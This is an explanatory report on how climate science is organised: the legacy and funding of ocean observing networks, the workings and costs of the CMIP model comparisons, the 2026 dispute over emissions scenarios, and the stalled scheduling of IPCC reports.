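Some of the research would have happened without the WCRP. American ships completed a long Atlantic section and several Pacific ones in the late 1980s, before the field phase began, and WOCE counted them as its own. NASA had wanted another ocean satellite since its first, SEASAT, failed after about 100 days in 1978. The idea of WOCE also came from outside the WCRP. Oceanographers discussed it in Miami in 1979, at a meeting of a climate committee formed by their own international bodies, and the JSC later joined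 those bodies as a sponsor.

The complete grid seems less likely to have happened without a common plan. Large surveys were out of favour and American budgets for oceanography were shrinking. By Wunsch's account, the weather forecasters had also "essentially commandeered" ships for the global experiment of 1979, which upset some oceanographers. Separate national surveys would probably have clustered near the countries that paid for them, as the repeat sections did in the North Atlantic and western Pacific. They would also have used different standards, making later comparisons harder.

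The IOC reports that its Assembly called WOCE an "unqualified success" and credited the partnership of the WCRP's three sponsors. That assessment overlooks fairly large shortcomings, namely the six missing sections and the scarce repeats. But Talley, Koltermann and colleagues, in *Atlases Give Global Snapshot of Oceans in the 1990s*, describe the survey as the baseline for changes that ships have since found by repeating selected sections, and this baseline is the only part of WOCE that no country could have collected later.

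## Keeping observing systems funded after research projects end

The WCRP's tropical ocean programme left about 70 moored buoys in the Pacific when it ended in 1994, and its global ocean survey left a grid of ship sections and a new kind of float. The WCRP could not pay to keep any of them going, so weather services and research agencies have had to, with guidance from two coordinating bodies, the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) and the Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS). Some networks have grown since then, but others were shrinking by 2026, and GCOS itself was at risk of closing.

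### Why climate records take decades

Research agencies choose among competing proposals, and a proposal to repeat last year's measurements in the same place with the same instrument looks weak beside a new idea. Grants also end after a few years. In *Global Climate Observation Systems*, Dwyer, McGovern and colleagues conclude that such funding cannot sustain long records. They were summarising a workshop held after the COP30 climate conference of November 2025 by JPI Climate, a group of European research funders, so this conclusion comes partly from the people who award the grants.

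A little statistics explains why a few years are not enough. If scientists fit a straight line through *n* yearly averages, the typical error in its slope is about:

error in trend = *s* × √(12 / *n*³)

Here *s* is how far single years typically lie from the trend line. Suppose part of the ocean warms by 0.02°C a year and *s* is 0.2°C. After five years, the error in the estimated trend is 0.06°C a year, three times the trend. The error takes about 17 years to fall to half the trend, a common test of whether a trend is real. Where El Niño raises *s* to 0.5°C, it takes about 31 years.

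These figures assume that the instrument stays the same. If scientists replace it halfway through with one that reads slightly differently, and never run the two side by side, they have to estimate the difference from the same data they use to estimate the trend. That doubles the error in the trend, and detecting it takes about 27 years instead of 17. Switching to a better instrument can therefore make a climate record worse, at least for a while, unless someone pays to run both during the changeover.

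### Who pays for a buoy that helps everyone

Suppose a mooring costs $200,000 a year and is worth $50,000 a year to each of 20 countries. Its total value is five times its cost, but no country gains by paying for it alone. If one country has been funding it and stops, that country is $150,000 a year better off, while the other 19 together lose $950,000 a year.

The benefits are just as widely spread. India has no Pacific coast, but *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31* (Pardikar, 2026) attributes a 13% shortfall in India's rain to that year's El Niño. Indian farmers therefore have an interest in Pacific buoys thousands of kilometres away.

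Supporters of observing systems often argue for funding by estimating the systems' value. Dwyer and colleagues report that the European Union's climate data service returns between 10 and 100 times its cost. The range is wide, and even the highest figure would not settle who should pay. The workshop's other proposal, to treat measuring networks as national infrastructure like roads and bridges, leaves the same question open, because measuring networks also serve other countries, while a road mostly serves the country that builds it.

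A few countries, above all the United States, pay for much of the observing system. Greenhouse gas measurements around the world depend on a single American laboratory for calibration, according to Dwyer and colleagues.

### The Pacific moorings after 1994

NOAA later moved responsibility for running the Tropical Atmosphere Ocean (TAO) array from its research laboratory in Seattle to the National Weather Service, the part of the agency that issues forecasts. An undated NOAA page describes the laboratory and the Weather Service working to complete the transfer. The laboratory continued to use the Pacific data from TAO, kept responsibility for an Atlantic array begun in 1997, and developed another array in the Indian Ocean.

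The transfer made sense because a forecasting service needs the same measurements every day and has little reason to prefer a new experiment. But it did not make the array easier to maintain. The moorings were designed to last one year, and a ship normally replaced each one annually. If replacements were spread evenly through the year and every buoy failed on its due date, half the array would have stopped reporting six months after the last voyage, and all of it after twelve. An agency that cuts ship time to save money can therefore lose most of the array within a year.

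Dwyer and colleagues report that half of the world's tropical moorings have disappeared in recent years. They do not give separate figures for TAO, which forecasters took over, and the arrays that researchers kept, so it is unclear from their work whether the transfer protected TAO.

Scientists also reconsidered the mix of instruments. A redesign project for the tropical Pacific planned reports for 2016, 2018 and 2020, according to GCOS. By 2026 the system combined moored buoys with floats, drifters and satellites, according to Saildrone (2026), a company that makes ocean drones. This mix is less likely to fail all at once, because satellites and floats keep working when a ship is late. But they only partly replace moorings, which can record wind and temperatures below the surface at the same spot every hour. Floats drift and do not measure wind, and satellites cannot measure temperatures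 below the surface.

In September 2026, four of Saildrone's vehicles were on their way from Honolulu to the equator to observe for NOAA an El Niño that had begun in May. Sending them after the event had begun resembles the idea, abandoned after 1982, of sending ships only once an El Niño showed signs of starting. The drones are easier to justify as an addition to permanent instruments than as a replacement for them.

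NOAA predicted the 2026 event in spring despite having fewer moorings, which suggests that losing moorings doesn't necessarily make predictions worse. Floats and better models may have made up for some of the lost buoys. Forecasters could check by repeating the 2026 forecasts without data from the remaining moorings, much as Bengtsson and colleagues did with satellites. If the results hardly changed, the case for restoring the array would depend more on its value as a long record.

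### Argo and the repeated ship sections

Argo, the float array that grew out of the WCRP's ocean survey, has done better, although research budgets still pay for much of it. By 2025 it had more than 4,000 active floats, partly because the instruments had become more reliable. Its planned expansion to greater depths and to measuring ocean chemistry was further behind, at 55% of the target.

The float array's design keeps it from failing quickly when funding stops. If each float lasts five years and their ages are evenly mixed, about 800 of the 4,000 stop working each year. Even if every country stopped buying floats, 80% of the array would still be running a year later. Floats also drift, so the loss of one contributor thins the array without leaving a permanent hole. But governments can therefore skip a year's purchases without any visible effect, and may not notice the damage until hundreds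 of floats are missing.

Most floats go no deeper than 2 km. Scientists still depend on ships for deeper water and for samples that need a laboratory. An international programme called GO-SHIP coordinates repeat voyages along selected sections from the earlier survey. Research agencies probably find these voyages easier to fund than buoys, because each has an end date and comparing the results with the previous crossing gives scientists something new to publish. A delay also does less harm, because a ship that crosses a year late can still measure most of the change since the last visit, while nobody can recover a year missing from a buoy's record.

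An agency can still refuse any particular voyage. GCOS (2025) lists more ship-based measurement among the actions in its existing plan, and GOOS says there are very few observations of the deep ocean.

### What GCOS and GOOS can require

GCOS dates from 1992 and has the same three sponsors as the WCRP, plus the UN Environment Programme. It defines 55 "essential climate variables", works out what countries need to measure, assesses whether they do so, and plans how to fill the gaps (GCOS, *Statement at SBSTA 64*, 2026). GOOS coordinates ocean observations from 13 networks, to which 84 countries contribute more than 8,000 instrument platforms. Neither body can order a government to buy or maintain instruments.

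WMO has somewhat more authority, because it has made a basic set of weather and climate observations mandatory. Many poorer countries cannot afford them, so a UN fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, helps to pay. According to WMO, more than 100 countries had asked for support by November 2025, but only 18 were receiving money for investment, while 61 were receiving help with preparation. The weather stations that failed during the 1974 Atlantic experiment were also priorities on paper, and an obligation without money would probably not have fixed them.

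Governments mostly get advice, not binding requirements, on observing the ocean. WMO's latest guidance on gaps in observation recommends investments but cannot require them. It covers the ocean and ice as well as the atmosphere for the first time, and GOOS welcomes this as a basis for coordinated national action.

### The shortfall of 2026

In November 2025 WMO's *The Global Ocean Observing System 2025 Status Report released* (2025) called the ocean observing system "subcritical and at risk". Growing numbers of floats and other autonomous instruments were offsetting declines in other networks, so the total number of observations could stay high while moorings disappeared. The same month, GCOS told governments at COP30 that it had to "sound the alarm" about long-term records.

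The United States then began to remove more than 900 deep-sea instruments belonging to its Ocean Observatories Initiative, Anderson (2026) reported in June in *Ocean Network Research Cuts Leave Gaps in El Nino Analysis*. Eco-Business' *‘We really are going blind’* values the system at $368 million. The money already spent on equipment evidently did little to protect the system from a cut in running costs.

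GCOS invited comments until 27 November 2026 on a draft status report and a plan of ten priority actions. According to US CLIVAR's *GCOS Status Report and High-Priority Action Plan*, the draft identifies a risk to existing climate monitoring for the first time in the programme's 34 years. A lost year of measurements cannot be recovered, so this warning is more serious than the usual one about gaps, which countries can fill later. GCOS plans to publish final versions early in 2027.

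Governments discussed the problem at COP31. UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3* (2026), dated 13 November, "encouraged" developed countries and relevant organisations to help sustain the networks and GCOS. It also encouraged the UN fund to start supporting ocean observations. Pardikar writes that in the agreed outcome, negotiators called on "Parties in accordance with Article 5 of the Convention" to increase their support. Article 5 commits countries to cooperate on climate research and observation. Pardikar mentions no sums or deadlines, and a country that ignores the call will probably face no penalty.

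Two new initiatives are meant to raise money. WAM reports that WMO launched its Weather, Climate and Water Intelligence Commons on 6 May 2026 to pay for monitoring, forecasting and related services. According to World Resources Institute's *More Than 30 Countries Join New OceanEye Alliance* (2026), the European Union and Canada launched the OceanEye alliance in September to secure steadier support for GOOS, and more than 30 countries are taking part.

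The amounts under discussion are small by the standards of the proposed climate modelling centres:

| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US contributions owed to WMO for 2025 and 2026 | 30.1 million Swiss francs, or more than $36 million | Pardikar |
| Target for the WMO Commons | At least $100 million over five years | WAM |
| GCOS, minimal option | 0.2–1 million francs a year | Dwyer and colleagues |
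| GCOS, at the level of its best years | 3.5–5 million francs a year | Dwyer and colleagues |
| One ship for the Pacific moorings in the 1990s | $4–5 million a year | National Research Council |

The Commons would raise $20 million a year if it met its minimum target. The United States owes WMO about $18 million for each of the two years, so the new fund might do little more than replace one member's missing payments. The debt would fund GCOS at its highest funding level for six years. But GCOS depends on voluntary contributions, so settling the debt would not automatically save it.

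### Which handovers worked

Weather satellites are the clearest success. Forecasting agencies use them every day, and the satellites' operators plan for failures. CGMS (2026), the group through which these operators coordinate, puts continuity and contingency planning first among its priorities. Satellites that mainly serve climate research have less protection. Dwyer and colleagues warn that measurements of the energy the Earth receives and emits rely on a single satellite, and that measurements of water stored on land rely heavily on another.

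The Pacific moorings gained an operational owner, but a forecasting service can make little use of buoys without reliable access to ships. A complete handover would have included ship time and spare equipment in the same budget. Argo has held up better without such a handover, which suggests that research money can sustain an observing system. Many countries share its cost, and its instruments need little attention once deployed. The American deep-sea observatories had one main funder, so one government's decision was enough to start their removal.

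Kevin Trenberth and his co-authors argued in *Nature Climate Change* in May 2026 that nations share responsibility for the ocean system and should make long-term commitments to it. Revkin quotes the passage in *Ocean Observations Underpinning Climate Forecasts Are at Risk*. It is difficult to get a government to keep such a commitment when its budget is tight. Mathew Barlow, a climate scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Pardikar that upkeep "rarely gets the same attention and support as new technological advances". OceanEye and the Commons will face that problem after their launches, and the share of their money that pays for replacement buoys and ship time will be a useful test of how well they handle it.

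## How shared model experiments steer research, and what they cost

Climate modelling mainly needs computers and staff, which modelling centres already have, while observing networks need money every year for ships and buoys. The WCRP coordinates the modelling centres' work through the shared experiments of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The paper that describes its sixth phase, CMIP6, has been cited more than 10,000 times, according to *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025).

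CMIP pays for none of the simulations, but it influences which ones thousands of scientists analyse. Critics object to the work it creates for modelling centres and to the habit of giving every model equal weight, even those that project implausibly fast warming. In May 2026, a dispute about emissions scenarios also raised the question of who chooses which ones the models simulate.

### How CMIP works

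To join, a centre must run a set of baseline experiments. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, describe the set for the current phase:

| Experiment | What the centre simulates | What scientists learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial control | The climate of 1850, with constant greenhouse gases | How the climate varies by itself, and whether the model drifts |
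| Historical | 1850 to 2021, with the known changes in gases, volcanic particles, sunlight and land use | How well the model matches observations |
| Atmosphere only | The atmosphere above observed sea temperatures and sea ice | Which errors come from the atmosphere rather than the ocean |
| Gradual increase | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | How quickly the climate responds |
| Sudden increase | Carbon dioxide quadrupling at once | How much warming eventually follows |
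| Fixed sea temperatures (three runs) | The atmosphere above a sea that cannot warm | How much energy the added gases and particles trap |

The sudden increase in carbon dioxide shows why a common experiment is useful. At first the planet absorbs more energy than it emits, but this imbalance shrinks as the planet warms. Suppose a model has warmed by 4°C after 20 years, with an imbalance of 3 watts per square metre, and by 5°C after 150 years, with an imbalance of 1.8. One degree of warming removed 1.2 watts, so at the same rate the remaining 1.8 should disappear after another 1.5°C, at 6.5°C. Quadrupling carbon dioxide means doubling it twice, so a single doubling would eventually warm this model by about half as much, or 3.25°C. Scientists call this the equilibrium climate sensitivity, and they can compare it between models because every centre ran the same test. The imbalance does not shrink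 by exactly the same amount with each degree, though, so CMIP7 recommends continuing the run for 300 years instead of 150.

Centres also use the same input files. If one used stronger volcanic eruptions than another, nobody could tell whether a difference in cooling came from the model or the eruptions. CMIP7 encourages centres to supply their models with carbon dioxide emissions as well as concentrations, so that the models calculate how much forests and oceans absorb. In CMIP6, models run this way produced concentrations for 2014 that ranged from 15 parts per million below the real value to 20 above it.

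A data request lists the quantities that centres should save in a standard format. For CMIP7, 106 authors from 25 countries helped write the request, starting from 132 basic variables. Centres then publish their files through the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of about two dozen linked sites. Antonio reports in *Insights into Climate Computing* that the published CMIP6 data grew from 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) in June 2019 to more than 25 petabytes in 2024.

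According to CMIP, a panel of scientists and a separate infrastructure panel oversee this work within the WCRP's core project on Earth system modelling and observations. A small office with full-time staff has supported both panels since 2020.

### From the first comparison to CMIP7

In the late 1980s the FANGIO project compared 19 versions of atmospheric models and found that clouds were the main reason their climate sensitivities differed. The larger comparison that the JSC had called for began in 1990, but its models used observed sea temperatures and so could not simulate future climate. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, describes how modellers then added the ocean and, later, the historical record.

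| Phase | Date | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric comparison | From 1990 | Ten years with the same sea temperatures and sea ice |
| CMIP1 | Designed after a workshop in October 1994 | Models of the atmosphere and ocean together, in an unchanging climate |
| CMIP2 | Announced in January 1997 | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year |
| CMIP3 | Endorsed in October 2003 | The twentieth century and future emissions scenarios |
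| CMIP5 | Design published in 2011 | A new set of scenarios, including RCP8.5 |
| CMIP6 | Design published in 2016 | A permanent core of experiments and 22 endorsed specialist projects |
| CMIP7 | Design published in October 2025 | A short list of optional experiments for the next IPCC report |

There was no CMIP4. CMIP's third phase changed the project most, because scientists could compare the models directly with a century of measurements. Many more people also wanted the data, so the files had to be in a uniform format.

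### Why centres take part without payment

Modelling groups that took part once received computer time at Livermore, which gave many of them their first chance to run a model for longer than one seasonal cycle. Centres now pay for their own computing. In return for taking part, each gets the other centres' output, and thousands of users examine its model for free.

A centre that has spent years on a model also wants it to appear in the reports that governments read, and appearing there helps when the centre asks a government for money. Germany's weather service and six partners are preparing a joint contribution to CMIP7. DKRZ (2025), the German climate computing centre, hopes it will be "highly visible".

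Dunne and colleagues acknowledge that modelling centres bear most of the cost, while much of the credit goes to the scientists who analyse the results. CMIP now advises people who organise comparisons to offer co-authorship to those who supplied the data, especially on early papers. This is fair, but it provides no funding for salaries.

### The cost in staff, computing and storage

In 2017 Balaji and colleagues proposed 12 standard measures of a climate model's performance, including the energy and computing needed to simulate a year. Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024), in *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*, collected these figures from 14 institutions, mostly in Europe, that had taken part in CMIP6. Their sample covers almost 500,000 simulated years. (The paper's abstract gives 40,000 years for the whole of CMIP6, which must be a mistake.)

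Only four groups reported both their staff time and all the core hours they used. A core hour is one processor core running for an hour.

| Group | Staff time (person-months) | All core hours (millions) | Core hours for useful simulations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNRM-CERFACS (France) | 450 | 365 | 160 |
| IPSL (France) | 200 | 320 | 150 |
| NorESM2 (Norway) | 150 | 80 | 27 |
| EC-Earth (several European countries) | 115 | 46 | 31 |

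Together, the four groups spent about 76 years of staff time. If all 49 institutions registered for CMIP6 had spent as much on average, the total would have been more than 900 years. These four may have been unusually active, as a fifth group, Italy's CMCC, reported only seven person-months. Even so, the total was probably hundreds of years.

Less than half of the four groups' computing went into simulations that produced useful results. The rest included discarded runs and the long preparatory runs a model needs before its climate settles, so better planning could save only part of that computing.

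Finer grids need much more computing time. At one British institution, a version of the HadGEM3 model with about 11 million grid points needed 12,000 core hours per simulated year. The version with 1.3 billion points needed 589,000, nearly 50 times as many. This is one reason most CMIP6 models kept coarse grids and supporters of kilometre-scale models want a separate facility.

CMIP6 produced around 40 petabytes of data, and Britain's Met Office alone kept 10.4. Acosta and colleagues also estimate that eight institutions' CMIP6 work emitted 1,692 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about twice the annual emissions of an 80-person research department in Barcelona, including its travel and buildings. The emissions seem a minor problem compared with the loss of staff time and computing that could have gone into improving the models.

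### Should projections become a routine service?

In 2023 Christian Jakob, Andrew Gettelman and Andrew Pitman called in *Nature Climate Change* for operational climate modelling, which would make projections a regular service, as weather forecasts already are. Bjorn Stevens reached a similar conclusion a year later. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science*, he estimates that CMIP has become a $3 billion enterprise, in which research centres do the work of a public service. He thinks this serves society poorly and stifles research, and that a separate organisation should make the routine projections so that CMIP can return to scientific questions. Stevens knows CMIP6 well because he helped to design it, but he also has an alternative to promote, having led the 2024 plan for a network of new modelling centres.

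CMIP's organisers accept much of this. Modelling centres said in a survey that they could not continue as before, and Hewitt and colleagues call the old arrangement "unsustainable". In CMIP6, requests from 22 specialist projects arrived together, and centres hurried to finish everything in time for the IPCC's report. CMIP7 no longer endorses whole projects. It takes a limited number of their experiments for its Assessment Fast Track, an optional list of experiments for the next IPCC report, and lets the projects run the rest on their own timetables.

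This may help less than it appears to. The compulsory part of CMIP has grown slightly, because it now includes three runs with fixed sea temperatures that used to be voluntary. Most of CMIP6 was voluntary too, and centres felt obliged to do it anyway. Separate timetables are more promising, because a centre can postpone an experiment without missing the one time when everybody else runs it.

The longer-term plan is a "sustained mode", in which centres would update their simulations of the past every year and their projections every five years. The five-year cycle would match the global stocktake, in which governments review progress under the Paris Agreement. CMIP says the input files are currently updated only every five to seven years. Hewitt and colleagues want to test the regular updates within CMIP, then move them to a semi-operational body.

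CMIP's organisers have not found anyone to pay for this work. Dunne and colleagues write that no single centre, country or international body has the necessary capability. The people who prepare the input files also lack permanent funding. The people who run the Pacific buoys have the same funding problem.

### When two models are nearly the same

CMIP6 officially had more than 100 models, but many of them share code. Several, including Norway's NorESM, descend from the American model CESM. If scientists average all the models with equal weight, a practice that critics call model democracy, they treat the models as independent, and a mistake in shared code can count several times.

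One remedy is to give each model a weight that depends on how well it matches observations and how much it differs from the others:

weight of model *i* = exp[−(*D*ᵢ/*a*)²] / (1 + Σ exp[−(*S*ᵢⱼ/*b*)²])

*D*ᵢ is the difference between model *i* and the observations, and *S*ᵢⱼ is the difference between models *i* and *j*. The sum covers every other model. The scientist chooses *a*, which sets how much errors lower a model's weight, and *b*, which sets how similar two models must be to count as related. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to one.

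Suppose models A and B are near-copies that predict 4.0°C and 3.9°C of warming, while an unrelated model C predicts 2.5°C. A and B differ from each other by 0.1 × *b*, and both differ from C by 3 × *b*. If all three match the observations equally well, they have the same numerator in the formula. The denominator is about 1.99 for A and B, and almost exactly 1 for C. A and B therefore each get about half the weight of C.

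If A and B match the observations better than C, with errors of 0.5 × *a* each compared with 1 × *a* for C, the numerator is 0.78 for each of A and B and 0.37 for C.

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.5°C |
| Independence only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.2°C |
| Independence and performance | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 3.5°C |

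In the last row, the better match of A and B almost exactly cancels the penalty for being copies, so the answer is again that of the simple vote. The result also depends on the scientist's choices. If *b* were ten times smaller, A and B would count as mostly separate models, and the average in the second row would be 3.4°C.

In 2020, Brunner and colleagues weighted the CMIP6 models by performance and independence and projected less future warming than a simple average gives. CMIP's organisers considered going further and choosing a set of independent models in advance, which would also have saved computing time. Dunne and colleagues give several reasons why the organisers decided against it. A model's response to warming is unknown until someone has run the experiments. Also, the more measurements scientists use to judge the models, the smaller the differences in overall quality become, which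 makes the weights more arbitrary.

Shared code is also a poor guide to behaviour. NorESM2 has almost the same atmosphere model as CESM2, yet one version of NorESM2 has a sensitivity of 2.5°C and CESM2 has one of 5.2°C. This is a strong argument against weighting models by shared code, but a weaker one against the formula above, which compares results. Two models can still have similar climates today and respond very differently to more carbon dioxide, in which case a formula based on today's climate would wrongly treat them as copies. Weighting the models after the results are in seems better, provided that scientists publish the answers for several values of *a* and *b*.

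### Models that warm too fast

The sensitivities of the CMIP6 models ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. In 2021 the IPCC, drawing on a 2020 assessment of other evidence, gave a best estimate of 3°C. It considered 2.5–4°C likely and 2–5°C very likely, so the most sensitive models were above even the wider range. Some of them also simulated more past warming than thermometers recorded.

Zeke Hausfather and four colleagues, including Gavin Schmidt, warned in *Nature* in 2022 that because of these "hot models", researchers who averaged all the models, as they had with earlier phases, would exaggerate future warming. The error could affect studies of crops or floods by researchers who had no reason to know about climate sensitivity.

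The IPCC had avoided the problem in its own projections of global temperature by combining the CMIP6 results with observations and emulators. An emulator is a simple model that runs in seconds and that scientists can adjust to match the assessed range of sensitivity.

For regional changes, the IPCC compared models at the same level of warming instead of in the same year. If a model that warms too fast reaches 3°C in 2060 and another reaches it in 2085, scientists can average the first model's rainfall map for 2060 with the second's for 2085. This lets them use the first model's rainfall pattern without its excessive rate of warming. A city planning for 2060 still needs a separate estimate of how warm the world will be by then.

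Removing the hot models altogether would discard useful information. Dunne and colleagues cite research showing that many of them do very well on other measures, and that a low sensitivity does not make a model good. A model that warms too fast may still simulate some kinds of weather better than other models do. Scientists can also study the extreme models to learn why models disagree.

CMIP7 will therefore accept any model that meets its technical requirements, but it will publish the results of automatic tests alongside the model output. These results will probably be useful to climate scientists, but may be less useful to the consultants and banks that, in Schmidt's experience, have treated CMIP6 projections as real predictions.

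### The scenario dispute of 2026

Climate models cannot predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so centres use scenarios that other researchers prepare with models of the economy and energy use. The most controversial scenario, RCP8.5, is named after a warming effect of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It was the highest of a set designed around 2007 to cover almost the whole range of published scenarios. CMIP6 included a similar scenario.

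CMIP7 does not include a scenario with emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes the new scenario paper as calling such high emissions "implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist and longtime critic of RCP8.5, argues that CMIP's scenarios influence trillions of dollars of investment, but that nobody outside a small group can easily find out who chooses the participants or who they answer to. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, he counts 29 creators of the new scenario dataset, 16 of them affiliated with two institutes, IIASA in Austria and PIK in Germany. Of 64 people involved in the scenarios, 21 had co-authored at least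 one of the papers that established the previous two generations.

Pielke also points out that two climate philanthropies, ClimateWorks and Bloomberg Philanthropies, have supported related scenarios that central banks use to test commercial banks. The lead modellers for those scenarios also helped to write the CMIP7 scenarios. Pielke says that accountability has not kept up with the scenarios' importance, but that he is not alleging wrongdoing.

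In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt (2026) dismissed the idea that the new scenarios were an admission of error. Every phase of CMIP has had new scenarios, because emissions and policies change and the old projections fall out of date. He also defended the use of high scenarios in research. In one comparison, every model of the Greenland ice sheet simulated slower melting than was observed, even under RCP8.5, so an exaggerated scenario could partly make up for models that respond too weakly. For CMIP6, only the highest scenario produced 3°C and 4°C of warming in enough models for the IPCC's comparison of warming levels.

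Schmidt's points are persuasive, but they do not resolve Pielke's complaint about governance. He does concede a related problem, that CMIP seems to need about a decade to update its scenarios. He thinks annual updates would be possible if funders made them a priority.

Pielke's numbers support part of his case. Two-thirds of the 64 participants had not co-authored any of the earlier papers, which suggests a fair amount of turnover. The concentration in two institutes is more worrying, because colleagues who use the same economic models may share blind spots. But few institutions can do this work, so a broader committee would need more people with the right training. The link to the philanthropies is indirect, since Pielke describes them as paying for the banks' scenarios, not for CMIP's.

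The committee can also respond to criticism. In an earlier post, Pielke Jr. welcomed its workshop in Reading, England, for identifying "many useful correctives". Publishing how CMIP selects scenario authors, and what funding and other interests those authors have, would meet much of his complaint with little effort. It would also fit the JSC's new rule on conflicts of interest.

### Does CMIP direct research or record it?

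Centres would run some of these experiments even without CMIP, because anyone who builds a climate model wants to check it against the past century and see how it responds to more carbon dioxide. Most of the compulsory experiments had been part of earlier phases, so they are largely normal practice for established centres, although those phases helped to make them so.

The survey of modelling centres is good evidence that CMIP also changes what they do, because centres would hardly have found CMIP unsustainable if it had only collected work already under way. CMIP seems to have the most influence on when they run simulations, which results they save, and which futures they explore. For CMIP7, the panel initially encouraged centres to begin with the highest scenario and one of the lowest. That makes sense for studying the full range, but if centres run out of time, scientists will have fewer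 simulations of the middle scenario, which is based on current policies.

People who use the data have less freedom than the centres, because they can only analyse what somebody has simulated. Old choices can also last a long time. According to Schmidt, ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, still uses CMIP5's projection of the sun's output from 2008 onwards, although that projection turned out to be rather inaccurate.

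CMIP has been better at finding model errors than at getting them fixed. More than 30 years ago, FANGIO traced most of the models' disagreement about climate sensitivity to clouds, and modellers are still trying to represent them properly. The CMIP6 models also tend to simulate warming in the eastern tropical Pacific, where observations show a slight cooling. CMIP7 demands less of modelling centres, so it should help to show whether the workload has kept modellers from fixing such errors. If staff gain time to work on the models and the errors persist, Palmer and Stevens will have a stronger case for a different kind of model.

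## Research timetables set by IPCC reports

Modelling centres hurried to finish their CMIP6 simulations because an IPCC report was due. The IPCC, which WMO and UNEP set up in 1988, does no research. Hundreds of unpaid authors assess what other scientists have published, and governments approve the summaries. When governments choose a date for a report, they also set a deadline for thousands of scientists whom the IPCC does not employ or fund. Governments have not agreed on dates for the next three main reports, and in December 2026 they postponed the decision again.

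### How a publication date becomes a research deadline

The IPCC sets a cut-off date for each report and includes only papers that a journal has accepted by then. According to an IPCC newsletter, this keeps the assessment reasonably up to date and still gives the authors time to evaluate everything they include.

New climate simulations have to be ready long before an IPCC report. Scientists design the experiments and prepare the input data, modelling centres run them and publish the output, other scientists analyse it and write papers, and journals review the papers. Research on the effects of climate change takes even longer, because people who model crops or floods usually need the climate models' output before they can start.

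The sixth assessment cycle (AR6) produced reports on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions), followed by a synthesis. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the next reports gives the official dates, which fit together with CMIP6 as follows, starting from the end:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Synthesis report |
| April 2022 | Mitigation report |
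| February 2022 | Report on impacts and adaptation |
| August 2021 | Physical science report |
| June 2019 | The CMIP6 archive holds 2 petabytes of model output |
| September 2017 | Governments agree on the timetable |
| 2016 | Modellers publish the design of CMIP6 |
| October 2015 | The cycle begins |

Modellers published their design about a year before governments agreed on the timetable, so they were planning without a fixed deadline. In June 2019, 26 months before the physical science report, the archive held less than a tenth of its 2024 volume. Not all of the later data was meant for the IPCC, but much of it must have arrived while scientists were already analysing data, writing papers and taking them through review. The pandemic then delayed the reports, which presumably let in some papers that would otherwise have missed the cut-off.

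Researchers studying climate impacts had even less time. In 2022, *Nature* published the warning that some CMIP6 models warmed too fast. Any paper cited in the February 2022 report on impacts had already passed review, so the researchers could not have acted on the warning. Some may have known about the problem from earlier work on climate sensitivity, but an ecologist or a flood engineer could easily have missed it.

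### Is a shared deadline good for research?

A common date gives modelling centres a reason to run the same experiments at the same time. Without one, some would finish years before others, leaving scientists fewer models to compare. The date also gives the work an audience. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the IPCC's role in advising governments is "a very strong motivator" for many climate scientists. The International Court of Justice relied mainly on IPCC reports for the science in its 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

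Attention may also bring money. According to WCRP, CMIP's leaders reported at the JSC's April 2026 session that they had new sponsorship, a European tender to extend the input data, and two large EU research projects that include substantial CMIP work. It is hard to know how much of this support depends on the IPCC, because the businesses and public agencies that use climate projections also want the data.

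One objection is that the work has outgrown the time available. An undated summary, *IPCC 1 pager*, reports that IPCC authors assessed about 30,000 publications in the fifth cycle and more than 66,000 in the sixth. For the physical science report, 234 authors reviewed 14,000 papers and dealt with 78,000 review comments, an average of about 60 papers and 330 comments per author. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) identifies colleagues dropping out as one theme in these authors' replies to a later survey.

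These numbers measure how much work the IPCC's authors have, but they are poor evidence that the deadline made the research worse. A better test would compare papers accepted just before a cut-off with papers on the same subjects from a year later. If the earlier papers needed more corrections or their results held up less often, the deadline probably did some harm.

CMIP's survey of modelling centres and the 2018 review of the WCRP provide stronger evidence that the timetable burdens the centres. Each cycle also repeats many of the previous cycle's experiments, which is useful when the models have changed, because scientists can see whether an old error has gone. But a centre that has had no time to improve its model between cycles mostly gets the same answer again, at great expense.

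### Six failed attempts to agree on dates

The seventh cycle (AR7) began in July 2023. Six months later, governments agreed to publish its synthesis report in 2029, but they failed to agree on dates for the three main reports at meetings in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. They failed for a sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended that meeting and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

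They disagree about whether all the reports should be ready for the second global stocktake under the Paris Agreement, which ends at the COP33 climate conference in November 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that remained after Addis Ababa:

| Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
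| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
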